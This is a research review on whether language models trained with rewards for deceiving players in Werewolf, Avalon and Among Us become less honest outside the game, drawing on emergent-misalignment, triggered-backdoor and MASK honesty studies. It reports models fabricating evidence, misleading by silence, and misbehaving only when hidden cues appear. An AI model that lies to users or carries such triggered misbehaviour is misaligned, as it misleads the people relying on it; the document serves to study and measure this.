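# Testing whether deception learned in games spreads beyond the game

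## What it would mean for deception learned in a game to spread

In social deduction games such as Werewolf (also known as Mafia), Avalon and Among Us, some players hide their roles and the others try to identify them through discussion and votes. A minority wins mainly by misleading the other players, who win mainly by working out the truth and sharing it. Researchers use these games to study language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, because the game program records what each player is hiding. Some researchers only have a model play. Others also train it on the games to play better, which in a deceptive role usually means misleading people better. It is a separate question whether this training also makes the model less honest with a user who wants help with a contract or a piece of code.

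### One round of Werewolf

In one example game, two of the six players are werewolves and four are on the village side. The werewolves know each other. The villagers know only their own roles, but one of them, the seer, may learn one player's role each night. At night the werewolves secretly choose a player to kill. By day the survivors talk and then vote to exile someone. The village wins once both werewolves are out, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the surviving players.

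Suppose that on the first night the werewolves, Dan and Eve, kill Ana, while Ben, the seer, checks Dan. In the morning Ben announces that he is the seer and that Dan is a werewolf. Dan answers that he himself is the seer, that he checked Ben, and that Ben is the werewolf. This lie is sensible because nobody can see anybody else's card. Carla, an ordinary villager, says she will vote against Dan because he claimed to be the seer only after Ben did. That leaves Farid with the deciding vote. If he believes Dan, the village exiles its seer and the werewolves win.

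A language model plays this round as a series of text completions. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup. On each player's turn, the game program assembles a prompt from the rules, that player's own role and the public transcript so far. The model writes a reply, which the program parses into a move, such as a vote or an accusation. If the phase is public, the program also adds the reply to the transcript. So the model that plays Dan receives a prompt that identifies Dan as a werewolf, and it writes Dan's false claim as the continuation.

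In Avalon, players propose teams for missions and vote on whether to approve them, and evil players who get onto a team can make the mission fail. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil but has to hide it, because an evil player called the Assassin can still win the game for the evil side at the end by guessing who Merlin is. Even a truthful role can therefore involve some concealment. In Among Us, crewmates on a spaceship complete tasks while impostors fake tasks and kill crewmates. The players hold a discussion and a vote whenever somebody reports a body or calls a meeting. Researchers also write their own variants, such as *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025), in which a few traitors try to mislead a majority of "faithful" players.

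### How training changes a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each next word is, given the text so far. A model that is only prompted to play has the same weights after the game as before it, so the game cannot change how it behaves elsewhere. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) only prompted the eighteen models they ran as crewmates and impostors in *Among Us*.

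Training does change the weights, and developers usually train a model in one of two ways. The first is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers split recorded games into pairs of a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, then adjust the weights to raise *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of the recorded reply given the prompt. If the recordings include speeches like Dan's, the model is trained to produce that kind of sentence after that kind of prompt, and nothing in the procedure marks the sentence as false.

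The second way is reinforcement learning, where the model plays the game and gets a reward based on the result. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the model's side wins and 0 if it loses. The training algorithm then makes replies from better-than-average games more probable and replies from worse ones less probable. If werewolves who lie win more often, lying becomes more common, even if nobody shows the model an example of a lie.

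Zhang and colleagues found that wins and losses were a noisy signal in their experiments, so they also built a finer reward. One part, which they call social reading, scores the model's guesses about hidden roles. Another, social influence, scores whether the other players' later votes move the way the model intended. A werewolf's influence score goes up when villagers suspect each other or spare the wolves. Another term subtracts points for revealing hidden information in public. None of these terms depends on whether the player said anything false, so a werewolf could earn the reward through lies, misleading truths, or well-timed silence.

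### Lies, deception and honesty

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define lying as intentionally saying something factually incorrect, and deception as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead and gain an advantage. Dan's claim to be the seer is a lie. One of their impostors, by contrast, wrote in its private reasoning that it should blend in, then wondered aloud where another player had gone. Such a remark can be true and still be deception, because its purpose is to move suspicion elsewhere.

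Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition avoids the question of whether a model has intentions, because it requires only a regular pattern of behaviour. It is therefore broad, and their survey includes models that repeat common misconceptions from their training text, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis.

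That case is better kept separate from the question of spread, because it concerns accuracy, which is believing what is true. Honesty is saying what one believes. A model that believes the arthritis story and repeats it is inaccurate but honest. A model that answers correctly when asked neutrally, but gives the opposite answer when a user pressures it, is dishonest. "Belief" here is shorthand for the answer the model gives when it is not under pressure, and the lie rate is the share of test items on which the model states the opposite of that answer. Game training could easily damage a model's accuracy, as fine-tuning on any narrow task might, and in a careless test this would look like a fall in honesty.

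Deception by omission is the harder case. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four models choose among four rooms, three with food and one deadly, and told only one model which room was deadly. They count that model as deceptive if it neither shares the information nor uses it to help the others. By this broad definition, deception occurred in 73% of runs, but only one run was classified as a false statement about a room's safety or the model's own knowledge. Most of the rest were classified as lures (proposing the deadly room to another model) or silence. Each run gets only one classification, so some lures may also have contained false statements. Even so, the gap is large enough that an experiment testing only for false statements could miss a model that has learned to mislead by keeping quiet.

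Capability, which is how well a model can deceive when asked to, also has to stay separate from propensity, which is how often it deceives when nobody asks. A model that writes a convincing speech for a werewolf on request has the capability, while telling a programmer that the tests passed without having run them shows the propensity. *Four Bridges* measures propensity, since no instruction to deceive appears in the game. Models deceived in anywhere from 6% of runs, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to 100%, for three other models. An impostor's win rate in Among Us is closer to a measure of capability, because the role calls for deception.

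Deception learned in a game spreads, or transfers, when training on the game changes the model's behaviour outside it. An increase in lying when the model plays a werewolf in the game does not count, however large it is.

### What might happen, and why

The most worrying prediction is that the model becomes a more deceptive character in general. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a language model first learns from text to simulate many kinds of character, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. On this view, each rewarded lie is evidence about what the Assistant is like, and a character who lies to win at Werewolf might also lie to customers. There is some support for this from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example behaves badly more broadly.

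Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that fine-tuning for honesty on data unrelated to its tests raised average honesty on those tests from 27% to 52%. Dishonesty might also spread beyond its training data, though it may not behave the way honesty does.

But the same theory of personas also gives a reason to worry less. Anthropic's *persona selection model* post describes a model that became more broadly malicious after learning to cheat, but not when the training prompt had explicitly asked it to cheat. The post compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play. Everyone playing Werewolf has agreed to the lying. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, treats honesty as close to an absolute rule for himself but makes an exception for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances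 and betrayals, because the players have consented to falsehoods. If a model understands that permission as a person would, game training might make it better at lying without making it more willing to lie.

Greater ability to deceive would be a problem in itself. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) predicts an escalation from games to other uses. Drawing on an earlier review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, it argues that the mechanisms are "directly transferable" to disinformation, fraud and social engineering, because the harmless and harmful applications share training methods and objectives. Zhang and colleagues likewise call social influence a dual-use capability. The escalation argument seems right about techniques, but it gives little guidance on whether the model's own honesty would change. A scammer could get better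 lies out of a game-trained model on request while the model answered everyone else as honestly as before.

The deception may also stay attached to features of the game. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were poisonous fish dishes. The model then gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. For a model trained on Werewolf, the cues might be a secret role, numbered players or an approaching vote. Some real tasks have those features, such as a negotiation with private information or a committee that has to remove one candidate. Dubiński and colleagues also found that prompts meant to excuse bad behaviour during training could later trigger it, which makes the school-play argument less reassuring.

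Deception learned in a game may not spread at all. In the recordings, players assigned the werewolf role claim to be the seer, and a model can learn that pairing the way it learns any other format, without learning anything about honesty. A deceptive role also doesn't guarantee practice in deceiving. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model only as Avalon's Assassin, it won more often with less talk, often just agreeing briefly with everybody and saving its effort for the final guess at Merlin. Still, hidden-role games provide private knowledge of the truth, a reason to hide it, and repeated success at hiding it over many turns, which training on plain wrong answers does not. It is an open question which training signal, if any, would instil general dishonesty, and these games are a more demanding test of it than a set of false answers.

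Finally, game training might do some good by making models better at detecting deception. A villager wins by identifying the werewolves, and Zhang and colleagues found that reward improved models' ability to infer hidden roles more reliably than their ability to persuade. *Carrot-Parsnip*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a deliberately small deduction game, offers some evidence that models which detect deception better do not necessarily deceive better, so it may be possible to train detection without training deception. In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's ratings, however, models trained with reinforcement learning on other tasks were much stronger as deceivers than as detectors. None of those models had trained on the game, so the ratings are weak evidence of what game training would do. Working out from votes who is a werewolf may also be a different skill from telling whether a witness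 statement is false.

These predictions can be partly true together, and they differ in what an experiment should find outside the game:

| Prediction | Lie rate on ordinary tasks | Lie rate on tasks with game-like cues | Skill at lying on request | Detection of others' lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General disposition | rises | rises | may rise | no clear prediction |
| Skill tied to game cues | flat | rises | may rise | no clear prediction |
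| Ability without willingness | flat | flat | rises | no clear prediction |
| No change | flat | flat | flat | flat |
| Benefit | flat or falls | flat or falls | no clear prediction | rises |

### What a sound study has to measure

Telling these outcomes apart requires four measurements. The most basic is the model's honesty outside the game, measured on the same test items before and after training. Some of the items resemble the game and some do not. Without the earlier score, researchers cannot tell whether training changed the model's honesty or the model was already like that.

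The next step is to train a matched control, a model that gets the same kind and amount of training but with a reward that never favours deception. Suppose the game-trained model's lie rate rises from 20% to 32% and the control's rises from 20% to 28%. The estimate of spread is the difference between the two changes, (32 − 20) − (28 − 20) = 4 percentage points. Without the control, a reader would have attributed the full 12-point rise to deception learned in the game.

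A study also needs measures of the model's persona, taken from its answers or from its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). These help show whether a rise in lying is part of a broader change of character or a narrower habit. Finally, the study needs to test how well the model detects lies in statements by speakers who are not playing a game, because improvement there is the one benefit that might justify training a model on such games.

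## What studies that trained models on deception games have measured

At least four studies from 2025 and 2026 trained language models on social deduction games and described the training in enough detail to compare. All four measured how well the trained models played, but none reported in its main text whether the training made a model less honest outside the game.

Earlier work on Werewolf often trained a component separate from the language model. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2024) describes one system that used reinforcement learning to choose among candidate actions, another that trained a reasoning module called the Thinker, and one that learned which discussion tactic to use. Training such a component can't make the same language model less honest as a coding assistant, because the assistant doesn't use it. The four newer studies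 train the language model that produces the dialogue. Other work includes *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025), which applies a method called iterative latent space policy optimization.

### An impostor that earns reward by lowering suspicion

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained RWKV, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to play a text version of Among Us. One impostor and four crewmates move around a small grid of rooms. When a player reports a body, each player speaks twice, in messages of at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and then everybody votes. Before the discussion and after each message, the program also polls every living crewmate on how it would vote at that moment and records the probabilities. These polls don't affect the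 game, but both of the study's new training signals come from them.

The listening signal is ordinary supervised learning. A crewmate's loss is −log *p*(*q* | *h*), where *q* is the true impostor and *h* is everything the crewmate has seen and heard, so training raises the probability it gives to the right player. The speaking signal is a reward for changing other players' minds. After each message the speaker receives

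*r* = *B*(after) − *B*(before),

where *B* is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true impostor. Suppose three crewmates are alive and give the impostor probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8. One of them says something, and the probabilities become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, or 1.4 in total. The speaker earns 0.6.

The paper is mostly about crewmates, but Sarkar and colleagues also trained impostors. In the first stage, the impostor is a frozen model that never had a speaking reward. Crewmates and impostors then take turns training against earlier versions of each other. The impostor keeps the ordinary reward for winning, but the sign of its speaking reward is reversed, so an impostor whose message lowers the total from 1.4 to 0.8 earns 0.6. This rewards deception directly, because the impostor knows who the impostor is and earns the speaking reward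 only when the crewmates end up further from the truth.

How much the impostors learned from this is less clear. The study's numbers are about crewmates, who won twice as often with the full method as with plain reinforcement learning. The original models, including one with 7 billion parameters, won less than 20% of their games. Once the impostors had trained as well, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the training run, and Sarkar and colleagues saw no significant drop from the stronger opponents. They describe the impostors' behaviour only in words, reporting that impostors accuse somebody else, copy the way crewmates talk, and sometimes get away with it. Untrained impostors did the same to a lesser degree. The sample games in the appendix are not very sophisticated, and in one of them the impostor answers an accusation with "Shut Up!" and loses the vote.

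The crewmates lied too, often making up evidence to get enough votes against the real impostor. They did this because their reward depends only on whether the listeners move toward the right answer. A crewmate who says that Green was leaving the room earns the same reward whether or not it saw Green leave. So a model trained only as a crewmate is a poor substitute for a model trained to be honest, even though its side wins by finding the truth. Sarkar and colleagues call the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game, but say it may come from a small model's inability to recall what it saw. In that case, some of the made-up evidence would be mistaken rather than dishonest, and a bigger model might produce less of it.

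### A Minion that earns reward for votes against the wrong player

Zhang and colleagues started with the simple win-or-lose reward in six games. They trained one player against frozen models and changed its role from game to game, so that the same model practised both deceptive and truthful roles. This mostly didn't work. In Werewolf the average reward rose to about 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. In Avalon it went from 0.23 to 0.39, and in One Night Werewolf, a shorter version with a single vote, it ended about where it began. Secret Hitler, in which players elect governments and pass policies, had the best result, with a final reward of about 0.63. We would learn little from an honesty test on most of these models, because they barely learned to play and so picked up little deception from the games that could spread.

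They then trained separate models on single roles in Avalon. Only the Assassin model clearly improved. Results stayed noisy for Merlin, the ordinary Servant and the Minion (an evil player who has to mislead the others throughout the game). These runs are a useful ready-made comparison because they share a game and a reward rule but differ in the role, though the Assassin also needed to say the least.

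Training a Minion worked better when the reward described the deception. For this experiment Zhang and colleagues went back to One Night Werewolf, where the Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf's side wins. During the discussion the Minion picks an innocent player as its target. Its reward then depends on how many of the other players vote for that target and how well the Werewolf escapes their votes. The table gives the change over training for five models, apparently in percentage points:

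| Model | Votes for the chosen target | Votes that avoid the Werewolf | Wins for the Werewolf's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +36.5 | +48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +12.2 | +16.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +3.3 | +4.1 |

Of the experiments in the four studies, this one comes closest to isolating training in deception. The trained model plays only a deceptive role and knows that its target is innocent, so it is lying if it says that the target is the Werewolf. But it could earn the same reward by truthfully pointing out that the target has been very quiet. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't show whether a message works through evidence, confidence, repetition or some quirk of the models that read it. They report message length, which grew a lot for Qwen2.5-7B and hardly at all for Qwen3-4B,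 but not how many messages were false.

A related experiment in Avalon gave steadier gains. The trained model writes one message about a proposed team. The other players vote once without seeing the message and once after seeing it, and the difference measures its effect. Over training, the share of votes that went the intended way rose by between 10.6% (Qwen3-4B) and 21.3% (Qwen2.5-7B). But a good player can also earn the reward for shifting votes by arguing for a good team, and the paper doesn't split the results by side. The gains are therefore evidence of persuasion, but they don't show how much of it was deceptive.

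The study's most impressive results come from models that played the good side. One model controlled every player on that side and was rewarded mainly for social reading and social influence, not for the final win. Its win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from about 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon. Such large changes in behaviour would be interesting to test for side effects. They are weak evidence about training in deception, though, because villagers rarely need to deceive. At most, the part of the reward for moving votes has the same gap as the reward in the Among Us study.

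Zhang and colleagues also collected 178 blind ratings of nine-player games, half from before training and half from after. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average score for influence and coordination rose from 1.54 to 2.70, and the score for correct strategy rose from 1.21 to 2.38. Raters could see what each good player privately believed and were asked to consider whether its public statements matched. This comparison comes close to measuring honesty within the game, but it went into five broad scores, and Zhang and colleagues report no separate figure for it.

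The paper attributes the ratings to invited human participants, but one of its checks removes games because an opponent, Qwen3.7-Plus, overlaps with the "scalable evaluator". This suggests that a language model supplied some of the ratings. The paper also describes one of its curves as a placeholder for a run that had not finished, so some of its numbers may still change.

### One model in every role

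In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), Jiang, Shi and colleagues had a single copy of Qwen3-4B play every player in a game of Werewolf, a method they call OMAR. At each turn the model writes one message for each living player, using that player's private information. At the end of the game, each player on the winning side gets a reward of 1 and each loser gets 0, with a 25% discount for players who left the game early. All these rewards update the same weights, so the model learns from the werewolves' lies when the werewolves win and from the villagers' efforts to catch them when the villagers win.

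This trains a player efficiently, but it makes it hard to isolate the effect of practice in lying. If the finished model were less honest with users, the cause could be the practice in lying, the practice in suspecting everyone, or exposure to several thousand conversations about murder. If its honesty didn't change, the two kinds of practice might have cancelled out. The method's filter for bad training examples doesn't solve this problem, because a natural, well-argued lie can pass it. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 check each message and withheld reward from any that were unnatural for a player, showed no reasoning, broke the format or degenerated into repetition.

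The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% with the trained model. The paper also says that the model increasingly hid its identity, but the figures it gives compare werewolves who survived to the end of the game (59%) with those the others had eliminated (35%), not the model before and after training. The figures for manipulating votes (43% against 26%) and for villagers recognising deception (51% against 34%) also compare survivors with eliminated players. These results suggest that concealment helps a werewolf survive, but they don't show how much more often training makes the model conceal its role.

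Before reinforcement learning, Jiang's model was trained to imitate expert games of Werewolf that Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had collected for *Multi-agent KTO*, including the human players' lies. For that study, 17 experienced players annotated 331 games and wrote down the reasons for their decisions. Ye and colleagues trained 14-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 to imitate these records, along with explanations of the game's jargon and strategy guides that include tips on how a werewolf can pass as the seer.

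The format of this training data makes deception unusually explicit. Before writing a speech, the model fills in a short plan that includes the identity it wants to present to the others. A seer who speaks openly enters "seer". A werewolf who claims to be the seer would have to enter the same word, although its prompt says that it is a werewolf. The model may therefore learn to decide what to pretend and then write a speech to match. That seems more likely to carry over to other settings than a habit of saying "I am the seer" after a certain kind of prompt, but nobody has tested whether it does.

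After the imitation stage, Ye and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies labelled desirable or unacceptable and doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. They labelled night actions and votes by rules of thumb. For example, it was desirable for a werewolf to attack a player with special powers. They labelled speeches partly by the village's votes, assuming that a player who was voted out had probably spoken badly. They also used GPT-4o to check whether speeches contradicted themselves or the facts of the game. This check presumably allows a werewolf's false claim about its own role, since the game would be unplayable without such claims, and if so, the training discourages clumsy lies but not useful ones.

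The resulting 72-billion-parameter model won 61% of its games on average against a range of other models. Against expert humans it won 5 of 10 games as the villagers and 7 of 10 as the werewolves, which is impressive, though ten games per side is a small sample. Human players asked to judge whether each other player was a person or an AI were right about this model 48.9% of the time, compared with 76.6% for GPT-4o. To test its deception specifically, Ye and colleagues had it play the werewolves against GPT-4o villagers and counted the villagers' mistakes, such as poisoning one of their own. The villagers did worse on every measure than they did against the model from the imitation stage, which is good evidence that the KTO stage made the model a better deceiver within Werewolf.

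According to the paper's ethics statement, bluffing in Werewolf, like bluffing in poker, is "fundamentally different from real-world deception", and the ability should stay confined to games. The ethical difference is real for the players, but the main text describes no experiment outside Werewolf that could show whether the model's deception stays within games. The paper also proposes using the method for negotiation and argument among several parties. In a negotiation, the model would again have private information and a reason to mislead, but the other side wouldn't have agreed to be lied to.

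### Transfer to new opponents is a different question

All four studies make claims about how widely their training generalises, but the word "transfer" can make these claims sound more relevant to honesty than they are. Zhang and colleagues tested their nine-player Werewolf villagers against nine models, playing 100 games against each. The villagers' win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B. The paper calls this a "transferable policy capability", and the result shows that the villagers hadn't merely learned to exploit one opponent. Sarkar and colleagues changed the map, the number of tasks and the number of players, and found that the ranking of their methods mostly stayed the same.

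Ye and colleagues also changed the rules by replacing one special role, the Guard, with another, the Hunter. The model had already imitated 134 expert games that contained a Hunter, so the role was new only to the KTO stage, although they present this as a test on a new role. In this version, the model's average win rate was 56.3%, only slightly above GPT-4o's 56.0%, and it lost more games than it won against GPT-4o. Some of what the model had learned may therefore have been specific to the version of Werewolf it had practised.

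Jiang and colleagues are the only ones of the four to report results from social situations that are not deduction games. They used SOTOPIA, a collection of role-played conversations in which two characters have private goals, such as a seller and a buyer who disagree about a price. A model trained on SOTOPIA itself, Qwen2.5-7B, became better at finding compromises and showing empathy in these conversations. This was not the model they trained on Werewolf, so the paper does not show how Werewolf training affects behavior outside the game. One of the SOTOPIA scores also rewards a character for using promises to get its way. The paper's example is an offer of fried chicken tonight in return for a salad bar tomorrow, and the conversation ends before the deal can be kept or broken.

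The only measurement these studies made outside the game was of word prediction, not honesty. In an appendix, Sarkar and colleagues report their models' perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on LAMBADA, a standard test made of ordinary prose. After training on the listening signal, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity was 7.3, up from 6.2 for the original. So even training that did not reward speaking had a side effect outside Among Us, and a careless test could mistake this kind of decline for dishonesty.

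### What the studies report outside the game

The next table lists, for each study, the four measurements that a test of spread requires. Where a measurement is marked "Not reported", the research group may have run the test and left it out.

| Study | Honesty outside the game, before and after | Matched control | Persona measures | Lie detection outside the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | Not reported | Partial: crewmates with parts of the reward removed | Not reported | Not reported |
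| Zhang and colleagues | Not reported | Partial: the same reward rule with different Avalon roles | Not reported | Not reported |
| Jiang and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ye and colleagues | Not reported in the main text | Partial: imitation without KTO | Not reported in the main text | Not reported in the main text |

The partial controls are good at showing which part of a method improves play, but none of them removes the reward for deception while keeping everything else the same. The crewmates in Among Us make up evidence, for instance, and the model that only imitates expert Werewolf players imitates their lies too. It isn't surprising that the table is so empty, since these researchers wanted to build better players, and honesty outside the game was not part of the problem they were working on. Two of the groups nevertheless anticipated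 the issue. Sarkar and colleagues name truthfulness as an important direction for future work, and Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting rewards for influence by truthfulness and consent.

### Tests that would need no new training

Much of the missing information would take little compute to get, because the training is already done. To see whether a model lies more after training, researchers need only run the versions from before and after training on the same fixed set of questions. A large rise in the lie rate would justify training a matched control.

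Ye and colleagues are probably in the best position to test whether deception spreads beyond the game. They start from models that already answer ordinary questions, and they said they would release the trained model for research. Giving the same honesty test to the original Qwen2.5-72B, the version that imitated experts and the final version would show at which stage any change occurred. If the lie rate rose during imitation and did not change afterward, the copied speeches and strategy guides would be the more likely cause. If it rose only during KTO, the more likely cause would be the rewards for getting away with lies. Each speech has a planned identity, so they could also automatically count false claims about roles within the game.

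The five Minions trained by Zhang and colleagues are the obvious candidates for testing honesty outside the game. DeepSeek-7B learned far more vote steering than Qwen3-4B did from the same kind of reward, so its honesty should change more if the effects of this sort of training spread. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in many other ways, but a fall in honesty for DeepSeek-7B and none for the others would be worth following up. The group has published its code and game data, but its availability statement doesn't mention trained weights, so outsiders might have to repeat the training. They could still use the game records to count how many of the Minions' accusations were outright lies.

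Sarkar and colleagues have released their code and models, which anyone could use as a starting point. Measuring a lie rate requires a stable answer to compare with, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters may be too small to give one. It would make sense to keep only the questions that the original model answers consistently. If the release includes the later impostors, the best comparison for them would be the model trained only on listening, which has seen plenty of Among Us text but was never rewarded for speaking.

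Jiang and colleagues could reuse the arena they built for SOTOPIA, where a trained model and an untrained one talk to each other. They would only have to put their Werewolf player into it and ask the judge to also check whether the character said anything false according to its own private instructions. SOTOPIA gives some characters secrets to keep, so the judge should count silence separately from false statements. The buyer and seller scenario would keep Werewolf's private information and opposed interests without the game itself, which is about as small a step outside the game as one could take.

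## How emergent misalignment experiments test for spread

None of the four game studies reported a test of honesty outside the game, but researchers have compared models before and after other kinds of narrow training. In the best-known experiments, they train a model to write unsafe code and then ask it unrelated questions. These experiments offer a tested way to find out whether the effects of narrow training have spread, and which part of the training was responsible.

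### From insecure code to a misalignment rate

Betley, Tan and colleagues described emergent misalignment in 2025, and *Nature* published an article on the work in January 2026. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests paired with replies that contained security vulnerabilities, which might, for example, let any visitor to a website read its database. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. Its response to a request for philosophical thoughts included the suggestion that AI should enslave humanity, and some of its other answers contained harmful or violent advice.

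A figure like 20% depends on several scoring choices. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reused the original code data and eight of the original questions, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and described their scoring in full. They collected 100 answers to each question. A second language model, the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 100, separately for alignment and coherence. They discarded answers that scored below 30 for coherence, counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 50 for alignment, and averaged the misalignment rates over the eight questions. They repeated the training three times with different seeds.

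The judge's score is an average of the scores it might have given, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge puts a 60% probability on a score of 40 and a 40% probability on a score of 90, the answer gets 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 90 = 60 and passes as aligned. Fine-tuning can damage a model until it produces gibberish, so the coherence filter removes incoherent answers that the judge might otherwise mistake for malice. A stricter or looser threshold would change the rate for every model, so a comparison between two models scored in the same way is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

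These questions test for bad values and bad advice, which are different from lies. A model that answers that AI should enslave humanity could be giving the same answer it gives under any conditions, which would make it honest by the definition used here. A game-trained model could also answer all eight questions pleasantly and still lie to a programmer about its work. A study of game training that used only this test could easily miss deception that had spread beyond the game.

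### The same code with a different reason for writing it

Betley and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same kind of requests, but with secure code in the replies. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change. The comparison doesn't show which feature of the insecure replies mattered, though. It could have been the faulty code itself, or that the assistant appeared to be working against the person who had asked for help.

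To separate these, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code in the training examples but added an educational reason for wanting it. Broad misalignment did not appear. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, summarises the result in the same way and adds that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with the educational context still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without it. The models had learned the narrow behaviour, but the stated reason seems to have kept it from changing much else.

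This is the most encouraging result in the literature for games, because a prompt that assigns a player the werewolf role also gives that player a legitimate reason to lie.

But the protection was incomplete. Tan and colleagues gave the educational models a short system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) saying that the speaker was teaching a class on cybersecurity. The models then gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions a small fraction of the time. The original model gave none with the same prompt, and nothing in the prompt called for bad behaviour outside code. Some of the misalignment seems to have been there all along and to have appeared when the conversation resembled the training.

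Researchers can produce the same pattern on purpose. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure examples, each with an odd marker in the user's message, with 6,000 secure examples that had no marker. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the marker was present, so testing it with ordinary questions would not have revealed the problem. The cues in a game like Werewolf are easier to guess than an odd marker, but a trigger can also be an ordinary topic, as the fishing trip was for Dubiński and colleagues' model.

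In one experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to express harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. These models gave misaligned answers at a noticeable rate, while models trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues speculate that the models somehow perceive ill intent in the odd answers. The result suggests that a harmless setting doesn't guarantee harmless training, so a broader effect from Werewolf can't be ruled out just because it is a game.

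### Measuring dishonesty directly

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, come closest to measuring the outcome that matters for games. They fine-tuned open models on code, mathematics or medical advice. For each subject they had three versions of the data, equal in size, with correct answers, subtle errors or severe errors. They then ran MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question. If *M*(*x*) is the model's answer to the neutral question and *M*(*x*′) its answer to the version with pressure, the model is dishonest on that item when

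*M*(*x*) = *b* and *M*(*x*′) ≠ *b*,

where *b* is its belief. In one of their examples, a model that believes a product contains harmful substances tells a customer that it is perfectly healthy.

Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 47.8 for honesty on a category called "provided facts". It scored 56.9 after training on correct maths, and 34.3 after training on flawed maths instead. Because the correct maths raised honesty by about 9 points, the best estimate of the errors' effect is the 22.6-point gap between the two trained models. Comparing the model trained on flawed maths with the original would have given an estimate of only about 13.5 points.

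In other cases the missing comparison would have made the effect look larger. The next table gives MASK honesty scores for Qwen2.5-7B, where higher is more honest:

| Training data | Provided facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.8 | 44.1 | 50.0 |
| Secure code | 43.1 | 44.8 | 12.5 |
| Severely insecure code | 53.3 | 48.0 | 6.3 |
| Correct maths | 62.8 | 47.2 | 9.4 |
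| Severely incorrect maths | 36.5 | 46.4 | 2.1 |
| Standard medical advice | 74.5 | 85.6 | 14.6 |
| Severely incorrect medical advice | 32.5 | 98.4 | 9.4 |

Most of the drop in the statistics column came from fine-tuning of any kind. Fine-tuning on secure code lowered the score from 50 to 12.5, and fine-tuning on insecure code lowered it only 6 points further. If researchers trained a model on Werewolf and found a 40-point drop in this category, they would learn almost nothing about deception.

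The table also includes results in which models trained on harmful data scored as more honest. On provided facts, the model trained on insecure code was 10 points more honest than the one trained on secure code. Terrible medical advice raised the disinformation score, where higher means more honest, to 98.4, and to a perfect 100 in a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Hu and colleagues say that all these results show models becoming dishonest, which is too strong. The high disinformation scores may occur because a model damaged by fine-tuning answers requests for disinformation so briefly or badly that it never states the falsehood, which would raise the score without making the model more honest.

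The scores also may not cleanly separate honesty from accuracy. Hu and colleagues say the MASK score compares the model's answer under pressure with either its belief or the ground truth. If some items were scored against the ground truth, a model that had come to believe false medical claims could lose honesty points for being inaccurate. This is less likely after training on Werewolf, because the game teaches few false facts about the world.

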